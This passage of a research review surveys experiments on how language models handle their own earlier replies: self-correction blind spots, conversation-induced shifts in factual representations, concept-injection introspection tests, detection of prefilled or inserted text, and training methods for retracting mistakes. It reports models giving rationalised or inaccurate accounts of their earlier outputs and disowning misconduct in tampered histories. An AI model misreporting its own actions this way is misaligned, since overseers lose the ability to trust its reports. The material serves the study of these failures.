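However, the proof gives the opposite condition, that κ must be smaller than this threshold. The threshold is also positive only when ρ is below 1, and according to the main theorem, a model with ρ below 1 has no blind spot to correct. In their example, Petrova and Vejsiu put κ for "Wait" at about 0.243 and compare it with a threshold of 0.026, which corresponds to ρ = 0.95. For models with ρ of 1 or more, they say that training with rewards must reduce ρ first. Yet Tsui greatly reduced the blind spot of ordinary chat models by adding "Wait", without any training.

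The experiments seem to give the theory some support. Petrova and Vejsiu estimate ρ at 1.31 and 1.22 for two ordinary chat models, which had blind spots of 64.2% and 61.5%. For two reasoning models, they estimate ρ at 0.81 and 0.74, with blind spots of 9.8% and 7.4%. But the two pairs differ in many ways besides ρ, and nobody changed ρ to see whether the blind spot would change too.

The reported figures also conflict. The four blind spots average 35.7%, but another table gives 64.5% for the same four models without a correction method. The predictions said to match measurements to within 3.2% come from a line fitted to the data, since the theorem predicts only whether a blind spot exists, not how large it is. The theory as it stands is not a good reason to attribute the blind spot to token-by-token generation.

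### Changes in what a model represents as factual

A conversation can also change how a model represents the facts being discussed. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied this mainly in Gemma 3 27B. They gave the model yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and paired each question with both answers. They trained a probe to distinguish true answers from false ones using the model's activations at the word "Yes" or "No". The probe scores each answer along a single direction in those activations.

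For each question, the researchers subtracted the false answer's score from the true answer's, then added up the differences. As an invented example, suppose that for the question about sound, the true answer, "No", scores 3 and the false answer, "Yes", scores −2. The difference is 5, and the probe separates the answers correctly. If the scores are swapped, the difference is −5, and the probe scores the false answer as more factual than the true one.

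In a first test, a user announced that it was "opposite day" and two examples with wrong answers followed. The probe's scores then reversed, even for basic science questions. The probe may have learned to identify the answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the true one. Lampinen and colleagues therefore trained a new probe on data that included opposite-day examples, so that it had to identify the true answer in both situations.

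They then replayed two conversations that Gemma had not taken part in, using Gemma's name for the assistant. One was part of a published conversation about whether a model is conscious. In the other, an invented role play about chakras, the assistant ended up describing itself as a god. The probe's scores for general science questions stayed roughly the same, but the scores for questions about each conversation's topic reversed. The model's answers changed too:

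| Questions | Correct with no earlier conversation | Correct after the relevant conversation |
|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% after either conversation |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% |
| Chakras | 77.8% | 0% |

(For the consciousness questions, "correct" means the answer the researchers treated as factual, such as denying that the model has subjective experiences.)

The researchers supplied the conversations, so the text caused these changes. In the conversation about consciousness, the result was similar when Gemma wrote its own replies to nearly the same user messages. In this case, at least, the earlier replies affected the model whether or not it had written them.

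The probe's scores changed much less after stories than after the conversations. In the story tests, the user asked for a story, and the assistant's turn contained one about a civilisation inside the sun or a language model that becomes conscious. A model may adapt less to a claim when the context presents it as fiction. But the stories also differed from the conversations in content and structure, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the fictional frame.

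Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model's representations adapt to the role it is playing. The best evidence is a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it. The scores switched back and forth as the speaker changed, which a lasting change of belief wouldn't explain. In another test, adding a final exchange in which the assistant criticised its claims about chakras moved the scores part of the way back.

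The 12-billion-parameter Gemma changed somewhat less than the largest, and the 4-billion-parameter version changed little. Greater size may make a model more adaptable, or the smallest model may make less use of a long context. The researchers tested few conversations, and the probe's direction may not have the same meaning in all of them. A false answer that scores as factual on the probe is therefore weak evidence that the model has come to believe it.

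To test for causation, Lampinen and colleagues changed the model's activations just before it answered. Like Tsui in the experiment on the speaker's role, they changed them along a single direction, here one that normally made "yes" more likely. After the chakras conversation, the same change made "no" more likely on questions about chakras, but after the conversation about consciousness it still made "yes" more likely.

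The steering experiment shows that a conversation can reverse the effect of a change to the activations. The researchers measured the factuality scores at the answer but changed the activations one step earlier, along a different direction, so the experiment doesn't show that the reversed scores caused the wrong answers. Lampinen and colleagues leave open whether the reversed scores caused the errors and how the conversation changes the representations.

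## What models report about their own earlier text

When a user asks a model why it gave an answer, the model will nearly always offer a reason. That reason is informative only if the model can still use some of what it computed when it chose the answer.

### Asking for reasons after the fact

According to a common argument, a chatbot's explanation of an earlier reply can match its real reasons only by coincidence, because the transcript contains the words of that reply but not the computation that chose them. On this view, the model, like any other reader, can only work out why someone might have written those words. Its explanation usually sounds sensible because it has learned from many human justifications. Asked why it named Sydney as the capital of Australia, a model might answer that it confused the capital with the largest city. This may be true, but a geography teacher who knew nothing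 about the network would make the same guess.

When a model explains what it wrote earlier, it can still access the activations from that text, but it doesn't have to use them. Pretraining teaches it to predict the explanations that people write, and raters in post-training usually can't tell which of two plausible explanations describes the network correctly.

People also invent reasons without noticing. In one experiment, researchers studied a patient whose brain hemispheres had been surgically disconnected. They showed one hemisphere a snowy scene and the other a chicken's claw. The patient's left hand chose a picture of a shovel, which goes with snow. But the hemisphere that controls speech had seen only the claw, and the patient explained that the shovel was for cleaning out the chicken shed.

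A reasoning model may be in a similar position when the application removes its hidden reasoning between turns. One commentator has conjectured that this is why OpenAI's o-series models, such as o3 and o4-mini, tended to defend their mistakes. Such a model could learn in training that its replies follow from long reasoning, but that reasoning would no longer be in its context. It might then stand by an earlier answer that looks wrong, as if the missing reasoning had justified it.

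The commentator's main illustration is a game of twenty questions in which o4-mini claimed to have a secret word in mind. Any word it had chosen would have been in the discarded reasoning. Summaries of its reasoning show that at each turn it looked for a new object that fit all its earlier answers. In one game it ended up with the Statue of Liberty, but when the commentator asked different questions from the eighth onwards, it ended up with the Golden Gate Bridge.

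The game shows a model reconstructing a choice from its own replies, but it doesn't show that missing reasoning makes models defend errors. According to its reasoning summary, o4-mini at one point chose the Empire State Building and planned to answer yes to "Is it a building?", but it replied no. Missing reasoning can't explain this, because the model still had its reasoning for the current turn. The o-series may also have had little training on long conversations. In Sinha and colleagues' experiment, Qwen3 models that had lost their earlier thinking did not continue a pattern of wrong totals, although a total is easier to recalculate than most answers. A direct test would run the same conversations with and without the earlier reasoning and compare how often the model withdraws a mistake.

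### Changing what the model had in mind

An experimenter can test whether a model uses its earlier activations when it reports on a reply by changing the activations and leaving the text alone. Lindsey (2026) did this with Anthropic's Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. Lindsey first recorded a model's activations after a request such as "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activations for requests about other words. Lindsey then added the resulting pattern to the model's activations at a chosen point in a text, a method Lindsey calls concept injection.

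In the experiment on earlier replies, the model read a sentence and had to say what word came to mind. Lindsey prefilled the answer with an unrelated word chosen at random, such as "bread", and asked in the next message, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" Claude Opus 4.1 normally said it was an accident.

Lindsey then repeated the test, but added the pattern for "bread" to the model's activations over the sentence that preceded the supplied answer. Opus 4.1 then often claimed that it had meant to say "bread". The transcript was the same in both tests, so a model that based its answer only on the words would have answered the same way each time.

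Three controls make simpler explanations less likely. Injecting the pattern for a different random word did not have the same effect, so the concept had to match the supplied answer. Injecting the matching pattern after the answer, during the question about intention, also failed to produce the effect. And the model could still copy out the original sentence, so the injection hadn't replaced the sentence with text about bread. Lindsey tested 50 sentence-word pairs. The effect was strongest in Opus 4 and 4.1 and weaker in many other Claude models.

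When Opus 4.1 accepted the word, it also made up a reason for having thought of it. In one example the reason was plausible and the model stood by it, but with "bread" it seemed to recognise that its reason was bizarre and backed away from it. Its judgement about whether it had meant the word depended on its earlier activations, but the reason it gave was a rationalisation. A model can have some access to its earlier state and still give a false account of why it said something.

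Lindsey suggests that the model compares its reply with a stored representation of what it had intended to say. But the injection also changes how the model represents the sentence. If the sentence now seems related to bread, the model could work out again which word it would choose, arrive at "bread", and conclude that the answer was deliberate. It would still be using its earlier activations, but they needn't include a stored intention. Lindsey acknowledges a range of possibilities between recalling a plan and working it out again from the input.

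In another experiment, Lindsey told the models that someone might inject thoughts into their activations and asked whether they noticed any. At the best layer and strength, Opus 4.1 both detected the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. Its most common mistake was to miss an injection, and it never claimed to detect one when there was none. The base models did no better than chance.

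### Replications and objections

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, object that a model could pass the test for injected thoughts by noticing that something is unusual, without recognising that someone has altered its activations. Lindsey's design can't distinguish the two, because nothing unusual happened in the trials without an injection. Singh and colleagues added trials that used the text of the prompt, instead of altered activations, to push the model towards a concept. Four openly available models often reported these trials as injections, even when the instructions explained the difference.

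A general tendency to say yes could also produce apparent detections. Lindsey checked for this in Opus 4.1 by injecting concepts before unrelated questions whose answer was no, and the model didn't say yes more often. But *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that in small models, injections raised the probability of "yes" almost exactly as much for an unrelated factual question as for the question about injected thoughts. That paper notes that the problem may not affect models as large as Opus 4.

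Models also seem better at detecting an injection than at identifying it. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) repeated Lindsey's test with openly available models and still found some evidence of introspection after several controls, though the results depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. Models that noticed an injection in these experiments often made up what had been injected. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced detection and identification to different circuits in different layers.

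Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, designed a test that a model can't pass just by tending to say yes. The prompt contained ten labelled words. The researchers injected a concept at one of them or at none, and the model had to give the label of the affected word or answer "none". They scored only the first token of the answer, so the model couldn't use its own output as a clue. In trials with an injection, three models gave the right label 44%, 54% and 66% of the time. Guessing among the labels would be right 10% of the time. In trials without an injection, the models answered "none" 63% to 89% of the time.

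The researchers chose concepts that each model could locate relatively easily, so these rates are higher than they would be for concepts in general. Zou and colleagues also identified the attention heads responsible. One group influences whether the model reports any change, and one or two heads in a later layer help select the position. When the researchers restored the first group's normal outputs, the models reported fewer changes, even though the later heads still had information about the position.

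This doesn't answer Singh and colleagues' objection, since a model could locate an anomaly without knowing how it arose. Zou and colleagues instead argue that detecting an unusual internal state counts as introspection if the report depends on that state in the right way, so the disagreement is partly about the definition of introspection. When a model explains an earlier reply, it matters more whether its report depends on its earlier activations at all, and detecting an anomaly in them would be enough for that.

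Anomaly detection also doesn't easily explain Lindsey's result with the supplied words. An injection should make the model's state more unusual, and so make the model more likely to call the word an accident, but the matching injection made it less likely to do so.

Outside researchers can't run this kind of experiment on Lindsey's Claude models, but Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, tested whether Qwen2.5-Coder-32B could access its earlier activations. They injected a concept only while the model processed the first exchange of a conversation, whose text was fixed. They then stopped the injection and asked the model whether a concept had been injected. Any information the model had about the injection had to come from the stored activations of the first exchange.

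When asked a plain question, the model had a 0.2% probability of answering "yes" without an injection and 0.3% with one. When the prompt also contained a document explaining how a model could access its earlier activations, the probability was 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one. Even with the plain question, readings from the later layers showed a strong signal that faded just before the output, so a test of the answers alone would have missed it. The injection also shifted the answers to some unrelated questions that the model found confusing, by up to 25.8 percentage points, so some of the increase may not reflect introspection.

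Among larger models, the same document helped Qwen2.5-72B but lowered Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, below the 50% expected from guessing. The stored activations evidently contain usable information about earlier turns, but whether a model reports it depends on the model and the prompt.

Lindsey's question about intention gives similarly uneven results outside the Claude family. In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) asked it of ten openly available models after replies that someone else had begun for them. None of the models was reliable. On average, they reported 25.3% of the replies as intended, and their answers changed when the question was reworded.

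### Noticing replaced text

A model might recognise foreign text in its history because the text expresses an opinion it doesn't hold. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this with harmless choices, such as between indie and blockbuster games. They asked each model every question in seven wordings and kept only the questions on which it made the same choice every time. For Claude Opus 4.5, this left 652 of 1,527 questions.

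They then inserted text arguing for the option the model didn't prefer, either in its reasoning, at the start of its reply, or as a complete earlier reply. For commercial models that don't accept inserted reasoning, they put an imitation of it in the visible reply. After the model had continued, they told it that someone might have tampered with its text and asked whether it had written everything itself.

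Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of the insertions, depending on where they were placed, and never denied writing text that it had written. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3, four of the eight models in the main experiment, detected almost none.

The rates depend on how the question is asked. Opus 4.5, which had to answer immediately without reasoning, detected 95% of insertions in its reasoning under the most favourable conditions Wang and colleagues tried. Warning the models beforehand about possible insertions also raised detection, but it made them deny writing more of their own text.

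Wang and colleagues separately measured whether the model returned to its usual preference. Whether it did was often independent of whether it detected the insertion. The table shows how often Opus 4.5 did one without the other.

| Place of the inserted text | Detected it but followed the inserted view | Returned to its usual view without detecting it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 11% | 25% |
| Start of the reply | 28% | 12% |
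| Complete earlier reply | 4% | 28% |

Across all models, places and directions of argument, the correlation between detection and return was almost zero (0.08). The correlation compares average rates, so it shows that models with better detection didn't generally return to their own view more often.

Different features of the text also seem to affect whether a model disowns an inserted passage and whether it returns to its usual view. When another model rewrote the passage without changing its argument, the odds that Opus 4.5 would disown it rose nearly fivefold, but the odds that it would return to its usual view hardly changed. Whether the passage argued against the model's preference mattered far more for returning than for disowning. A model may therefore return to its usual view just because it is likely to express that view in any response, though someone reading the transcript might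 think it had noticed the insertion.

Outside these controlled questions, the models relied on various clues. Wang and colleagues showed them records of work on software problems and asked whether they had written the assistant's turns. Some models, notably Gemini and GPT-5.2, were more likely to claim successful attempts than failed ones. Claude Opus 4.6 denied writing almost everything, including most of its own successful attempts. Opus 4.5 distinguished its own software work fairly well but was close to chance on ordinary chats, while GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern. In some records, the testing software had accidentally left hidden formatting tags in GPT-5.2's messages. Opus 4.5 cited these tags as a sign that it hadn't written the text, and its answers changed when the researchers removed them.

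When the history contained serious misconduct, Opus 4.5 correctly said in 88% of cases that it hadn't written the earlier turns. This may reflect a preference for claiming successes rather than an ability to recognize its own text. Wang and colleagues had no examples of misconduct by Opus 4.5 itself, so they couldn't check whether it would deny writing those too.

In all these tests, someone asked the model about its authorship. To see whether models raise the subject themselves, Wang and colleagues replaced one assistant turn in conversations from two public collections with text from another source. When they asked about the replacement, Opus 4.6 did best of 14 models, rating the replaced turn as more suspicious than an original one about 80% of the time. Opus 4.6 hadn't written the original turns either, so this measures whether a model can detect a change of source within a conversation,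 not whether it recognizes its own writing. When the researchers simply asked the models to continue the conversation, the models almost never mentioned the replacement, and only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever did.

### More certainty after its own words

A model can also respond differently to its own text without saying anything about it. G. and Lindsey looked for such a difference in how certain a model is about the next token. They measured this with entropy:

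H = −Σ p · log p

where the sum runs over all the possible next tokens. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If a model gives "Canberra" and "Sydney" a probability of 0.5 each, the entropy is 0.69 nats. If it gives one of them 0.99 and the other 0.01, the entropy is 0.06 nats, and it is the same whichever city is the favourite. Low entropy means that the model is nearly decided, not that it is right.

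G. and Lindsey report that post-trained models have three to four times lower entropy when they continue their own text than when they continue text from elsewhere. Part of this difference could be because chat replies are more predictable than, say, web pages, so the researchers had five models answer the same 20 prompts and measured each model's entropy as it read all the answers. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. This was still true when all five were told to talk like a pirate, so the usual assistant style can't be the only cause.

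The difference was practically absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and grew with size, to between 0.1 and 0.4 nats at about 70 billion. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B didn't show it, but that model was reading answers written by the post-trained version rather than its own. A better comparison uses OLMo 3, a model with 32 billion parameters whose developers released copies from several stages of training. G. and Lindsey tested each copy on its own output:

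- **The base model** had about the same entropy on its own text as on other models' text.
- **After training on example replies**, the model had lower entropy on its own text, but only when the text was in the assistant's turn.
- **After training on preferences between replies**, the difference also appeared in the user's turn and in text without a chat template.
- **After training with rewards for checkable answers**, the difference grew somewhat in all three settings.

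The difference therefore appeared before the model had trained on any replies it generated itself. This doesn't fit the simplest version of the idea that a model learns to recognise its own output by training on it. G. and Lindsey suggest that training only on the assistant's turns may make a model more certain in those turns, and that each unsurprising token then makes it even more certain.

To test part of this explanation, they added a single token to a fixed text and measured how the entropy changed. If H is the entropy before the token, H′ the entropy after it, and S the token's surprise (−log of the probability the model gave it), the results roughly followed

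(H′ − H) / H ≈ a · (S − H) / H + β

Tokens that the model samples itself have an average surprise of H, so the first term on the right averages zero and any average change in entropy comes from β. For web pages, β was near zero. At the start of an assistant's turn it was strongly negative, so the model became more certain even after a token that was exactly as surprising as expected. A more surprising token pushes the entropy up. In the Australian example, "Sydney" had a probability of 0.06 and so a surprise of 2.8 nats, far above the entropy of a model that was 90% sure of "Canberra". G. and Lindsey also found a pattern in the activations that tracks surprise. Strengthening this pattern raised the entropy, which is evidence that the pattern is a cause of such increases.

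G. and Lindsey interpret their results as a move from simulating any character in a text towards acting as one in particular. Their measurements support a narrower conclusion. Lower entropy could make a model less likely to change direction after its own words than after someone else's, but they didn't test whether the model corrects fewer mistakes.

### Checking a reply against the question

G. and Lindsey also asked Llama 3.1 70B directly whether someone else had written the beginning of its answer. They used pairs of prompts such as "Think of a food" and "Describe haggis". Given the first prompt many times, a base model names many foods, while a post-trained model tends to name the same one. When the researchers began Llama's answer with "Haggis is", it usually reported that it hadn't written the opening.

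They then replaced the stored activations over the user's message with those from "Describe haggis", leaving the text and the activations over the answer unchanged. The model stopped reporting the insertion for all five topics they tried. In the opposite test, the model had freely chosen a food, and the same replacement made it report an insertion that hadn't happened. With the right timing, this worked for all eight topics.

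The replacement worked even when the researchers made it just before the model gave its verdict. So at that point Llama must have compared its answer with the activations over the user's message, instead of relying on a judgement it had made while answering. The comparison also seems to be separate from the effect on entropy. When G. and Lindsey applied only the part of the change along the patterns for entropy and surprise, the verdict stayed the same, and the remaining part reproduced the whole effect. This separation might explain why a model's detecting an insertion and its returning to its own view are so weakly related in Wang and colleagues' results, though Wang and colleagues tested different models.

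G. and Lindsey interpret the activations over the user's message as containing the topic that the model intended to write about. But activations from "Describe haggis" also represent a different request, so after the replacement the model may just be checking whether an answer about haggis fits a request to describe haggis. This check can't fully explain the result, because haggis is a good answer to "Think of a food" and the model still reported it as inserted. The model must have had some expectation about which food it would name, whether it had stored this expectation or worked it out again.

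### Likely text and actual authorship

These experiments show that models don't always treat text in the assistant's turn as their own. Post-trained models respond differently to their own text than to other text, and some can report an insertion. But when nobody asks, most of the tested models generally treat inserted text as their own. They may do so even when the text is very unusual. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.2 apologised for Wikipedia passages as though it had written them.

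Even perfect introspection would not let a model distinguish an unlikely word it sampled from the same word inserted by a developer. Tokens carry no label of origin, so in the same context, "Sydney" leaves the same tokens and activations either way. The model can judge only whether it was likely to say "Sydney". If it calls the word an accident on that basis, it will do so even when it sampled the word itself.

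This could help a model correct mistakes, because a model should withdraw an error that came from an unlucky draw. But comparing a reply with what the model would have said can't help it notice an error that it would make again. If the model really does favour "Sydney", that answer will fit its earlier activations, and the model will have no reason to disown it.

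## Attempts to make models revisit what they said

If changing a model's training or context makes it retract mistakes more often, that is evidence about why it didn't retract them before. The evidence is indirect, because a remedy can compensate for a problem without addressing its cause. A remedy also must not make the model retract correct answers.

### Corrections in the training text

Pretraining gives models little practice at correcting mistakes openly. In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested whether more practice would help. They trained models from scratch on computer-generated word problems in which each quantity, such as the number of backpacks in a school, depends on others. The models' usual mistake was to start a sentence about a quantity before calculating the quantities it depended on.

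The models' activations often contained signs of this mistake, even when the models had trained only on correct solutions. Just after a model had named a quantity too early, a probe detected the mistake about 60% of the time. The researchers used such a detector to delete faulty sentences and make the model try again. The model still had to rely on chance to find a better step, and accuracy on some of the hardest problems rose only from 78% to 80%.

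The researchers' other approach was to put mistakes into the training text. At the start of each sentence in a solution, they inserted a false start with probability r, naming a quantity that the model couldn't compute yet, followed by a marker meaning "go back". After each false start, they added another with the same probability, so a sentence had r / (1 − r) false starts on average, or 0.25 when r is 0.2 and 1 when r is 0.5. Every model trained on the same number of tokens, so a higher r meant fewer training problems. Even so, accuracy on the same kind of hard problem rose from 78% to about 94% when r was 0.5.

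After training on mistakes and their corrections, the model rarely made false starts of its own, going back fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average. Even when r is 0.2, a correct step is still four times as likely as a false start. Leaving the false starts out of the training loss made little difference.

The same text was much less useful to a model that had already trained on correct solutions. Adjusting a small set of added parameters did not teach it to correct itself, but retraining all its parameters on a large amount of the new text did. This seems to conflict with Tsui's result, in which training on reasoning traces greatly reduced a model's blind spot. Tsui's model had probably been trained on some corrections during pretraining, since adding "Wait" could already make it correct itself, while Ye and colleagues' models had not been trained on any.

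Both results suggest that lack of practice is part of the problem. But the false starts in these solutions last only a few words, and the model goes back before drawing any conclusion from them. Withdrawing an answer from an earlier turn may be harder.

### Rewards for a better second attempt

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) tested corrections across two turns. Gemini 1.5 Flash attempted a mathematics problem, then was told that there might be an error and asked to correct it if so. The message was the same whether the solution was right or wrong. The table shows the results before training and after four kinds of training on example corrections, as percentages of all the problems.

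| Training examples | Right at first | Right at second attempt | Wrong made right | Right made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| The model's own successful corrections | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| The same, plus right answers that stayed right | 53.6 | 54.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Wrong answers paired with separate right ones | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| The same, plus pairs of right answers | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0 | 0 |

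Training only on successful corrections made the model change more right answers to wrong ones. Every example began with a mistake, so the model was never trained to check whether there was one. Adding examples in which a right answer stayed right prevented most of these errors but halved the number of real corrections. In the last row, the model had stopped correcting anything.

Imitation also failed because the model's mistakes changed during training. It became better at correcting first attempts written by its original version but worse at correcting its own new ones. In a related failure, *First Try Matters* (2025) reports that training on a larger share of reasoning traces in which a wrong answer became right did not make the model more likely to correct a wrong answer.

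Kumar and colleagues therefore used rewards and had the model practise on its own attempts. A reward for correctness alone leaves an easy way out, which is to improve the first answer and then repeat it. Their method, SCoRe, has two stages to prevent this:

1. The model earns rewards for a correct second attempt, while a penalty keeps its first attempts close to those of the original model. It can't improve its score by perfecting the first answer, so it has to learn to repair it.
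2. The model earns rewards for both attempts, plus a bonus for progress from the first to the second.

SCoRe improved self-correction on these problems by 15.6 percentage points. Before the training, the model's accuracy fell by 11.2 points between its first and second attempts, and afterward it rose by about 4.4 points. Most of the improvement therefore came from eliminating the drop. The second message still suggested that there might be an error, so the experiment doesn't show that the model would reconsider an answer unprompted.

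### Using the model's answer to a complete request

Laban and colleagues found that models often fail when a user gives an instruction in pieces, although they can follow the same instruction in a single message. In *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a model's better behaviour with single messages to train it to handle information spread over several. They study two settings. In one, the user adds information over several messages, as in Laban and colleagues' experiment. In the other, the user states a complete problem with wrong values and then corrects them. Waiting for more information wouldn't help in the second setting, because nothing seems to be missing.

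GPT-4o read transcripts of failed conversations and attributed 70–90% of the failures to earlier replies rather than to a new mistake in the last one. Reading transcripts can't show how many of these conversations would have succeeded without those replies, and when Li and colleagues replaced earlier replies with "Acknowledged", they recovered only a seventh of the average loss.

For training, Chen and colleagues chose conversations in which the model did worse than with a single complete request. The model wrote G different final replies to each, and each reply earned

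R = V + S / G

where V is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. S measures how natural the reply would be if there had been no conversation:

S = (p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ)^(1/n)

p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities that the original model assigns to the reply's n tokens when given the complete, correct request in one message. For a reply of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, S is the cube root of 0.36, or about 0.71. A reply that keeps using an outdated value gets a low S because the original model would rarely produce it when given the correct value. Dividing by G keeps this term small compared with the reward for being right.

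The training used only school mathematics. The next table gives average accuracy for four models with 3 to 7 billion parameters.

| Training | Mathematics, information added | Mathematics, information corrected | Code, information added |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 67% | 26% |
| Example replies | 67% | 64% | 28% |
| Preferences between replies | 63% | 56% | 28% |
| Reward for right answers only | 72% | 77% | 30% |
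| Reward with the single-message term | 78% | 78% | 34% |

Training on example replies and preferences helped when the user added information but hurt when the user corrected it. In both cases the model learned from a good reply it had written in a different context, so this is further evidence that imitation is not enough.

Rewarding right answers alone produced most of the improvement in mathematics. The single-message term added about six points when information arrived in pieces, but only about one when the user made corrections. One of the four models did slightly worse with the term in the corrections case. Ordinary rewards could therefore largely change these models' habit of building on outdated replies, as long as training included conversations in which the habit led to wrong answers.

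Models can also be trained to hold off answering until they have enough information, which limits the damage from early guesses. On Qwen2.5-7B, an earlier method of this kind, RLAAR, raised the score for split requests from 55% to 76% of the single-message score, averaged over four tasks. Chen and colleagues' method reached 74%, or 77% when they also instructed the model to hold off.

### Training one model to answer alike in both cases

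Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Answers*, give the model more detailed guidance by using two copies of it, a student and a teacher. The student is given a split conversation, including its own earlier replies, and generates a final answer. The teacher, whose parameters stay fixed, is given the complete request in one message. At each token of the student's answer, the teacher computes its own probabilities for the next token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them.

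The measure of disagreement at each token is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

D = Σ p · log(p / q)

where p is the student's probability for a token, q is the teacher's, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. Suppose the student's earlier guesses lead it to give a wrong number a probability of 0.8 and the right one 0.2, while the teacher gives them 0.1 and 0.9. Then D is 0.8 · log 8 + 0.2 · log(0.2 / 0.9), or about 1.36 with natural logarithms. It falls to zero if the student adopts the teacher's probabilities.

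The student is trained to match the teacher only on the final reply. Earlier in the conversation, the student lacks information that the teacher has, so matching the teacher there would teach it to guess.

Training used about 6,000 mathematics conversations. The table compares several ways of training Qwen3-8B, with all scores out of 100.

| Training | Mathematics, one message | Mathematics, in pieces | Five other tasks, in pieces |
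|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.2 | 65.9 | 36.9 |
| Example answers | 93.3 | 65.9 | 46.1 |
| Reward for right answers | 91.3 | 74.8 | 34.9 |
| Larger model as teacher | 92.3 | 69.9 | 47.9 |
| Copy of the same model as teacher | 90.2 | 82.5 | 49.8 |

The average score for split requests across all six tasks rose from 41.7 to 55.1. A copy of the same model was a better teacher than a 14-billion-parameter model, so the student evidently didn't need new knowledge. It could already solve many of these problems, but something about the conversation was preventing it.

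The size of the benefit depends on the model. For Qwen3-4B, the same method raised the average score on the other tasks by 15.9 points but the mathematics score by only 1.7, even though the training was on mathematics. It is unclear why the gains are so uneven.

A test with a planted error gives more direct evidence that the training changed how the model treats earlier replies. Lin and colleagues gave the model a complete mathematics problem and put a wrong solution in the assistant's turn. The untrained model's accuracy fell from 90.2% to 33.0%, while the trained model scored 89.3%. When the wrong answer was a hint from the user, the untrained model scored 63.1% and the trained model 88.3%. The solution and the hint had different formats, so these results don't establish which speaker had more influence on the untrained model.

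A model could pass this test by ignoring all its earlier replies, which would make it useless for revising a draft. In a separate test that required information from an earlier assistant turn, the trained model scored 82.5%, the same as on the original split problems, so it had not simply learned to ignore its history. However, one controlled test is weak evidence of how the model would handle ordinary drafts and plans.

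Prompting helped much less than training. The untrained model's mathematics score rose from 65.9 to 72.8 when it was told to reset before answering, and to 67.0 when it was told to wait to answer until the request was complete. A model can evidently follow such instructions only in part while its earlier replies are still in its context.

### Starting again from one request

An application can also remove the earlier replies altogether. *ERGO* (Khalid, Jeyaganthan and colleagues, 2025) does this when the model becomes less certain, which it measures by the average entropy over the tokens of each reply. If the average rises by more than a set amount from one reply to the next, the model rewrites all the user's messages as a single request. A new copy of the model answers this request without seeing the old conversation, and the chat continues from there.

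The system raised five models' scores on Laban and colleagues' split instructions by an average of 56.6%. GPT-4o's score on database queries rose from 42.3 to 95.7, and GPT-4.1's score on mathematics rose from 70.7 to 91.7. Both final scores are slightly higher than those for a complete request in one message (91.7 and 89.7, respectively). But the scoring favoured the split conversations, as it had in Laban and colleagues' experiment, and the comparison scores came from that earlier experiment.

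Rising entropy seems to be a useful signal for when to restart. On a task that involved commands for other software, Llama 3.1 8B gained 12.5 points when entropy triggered the restarts, compared with 4.5 when they were random and 8.5 when they came at fixed intervals, even though the entropy method restarted least often. The entropy method also produced a larger gain on database queries, but there it restarted more than twice as often as the fixed schedule. Entropy would not reveal a mistake that the model had become confident about.

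Like the mediator that Liu and colleagues tested, this system can't show whether the user's scattered messages or the model's guesses caused the problem. The rewriting can also lose details. Llama's score for describing tables fell from 13.3 to 12.3, and Khalid and colleagues note that it had trouble rewriting requests that contained whole tables.

### Finding the misunderstanding

A full restart is wasteful if only one early message was misunderstood. In *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026) try to find the misunderstanding and repair only that. Their method, Loci, applies when there is a known list of things the user might want. The assistant records each exchange as a condition that rules out some of them. If the user rejects the assistant's proposal, Loci estimates the probability that each condition wrongly ruled out what the user wanted.

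Suppose an assistant has recorded that a user wants a direct flight before 6 p.m. for under $300, and the user rejects the only flight that fits. Four others remain. Two break only the condition about time, one breaks only the condition about being direct, and one breaks the conditions about time and price. If the assistant trusts each condition at 90%, it can multiply a flight's weight by 0.9 for every condition the flight meets and by 0.1 for every one it breaks. The first three flights then have equal weights, and the last has a ninth as much. Adding up the weights of the flights that each condition excludes gives these probabilities of error:

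- **Before 6 p.m.:** 19/28, or 68%
- **Direct:** 9/28, or 32%
- **Under $300:** 1/28, or 4%

They add up to slightly more than 100% because two conditions can be wrong at once. Loci drops a condition if its probability of error is high, asks the user about it if the probability is moderate, and otherwise keeps it.

Morosini and colleagues tested this on games of twenty questions. They planted the misunderstandings in the controlled games. In the free conversations, Llama 3.1 8B played both sides and made its own mistakes. The table shows the average number of further exchanges needed after a first failure.

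| Repair | Controlled games | Controlled games, 200 bird species | Free conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start again with nothing | 63.8 | 428.4 | 41.8 |
| Ask about the latest condition first | 13.8 | 25.8 | 20.2 |
| Loci, always drop the suspect | 30.2 | 217.0 | 11.1 |
| Loci, always ask about the suspect | 12.0 | 21.9 | 12.0 |
| Loci, drop, ask or keep | 10.0 | 20.5 | 8.1 |

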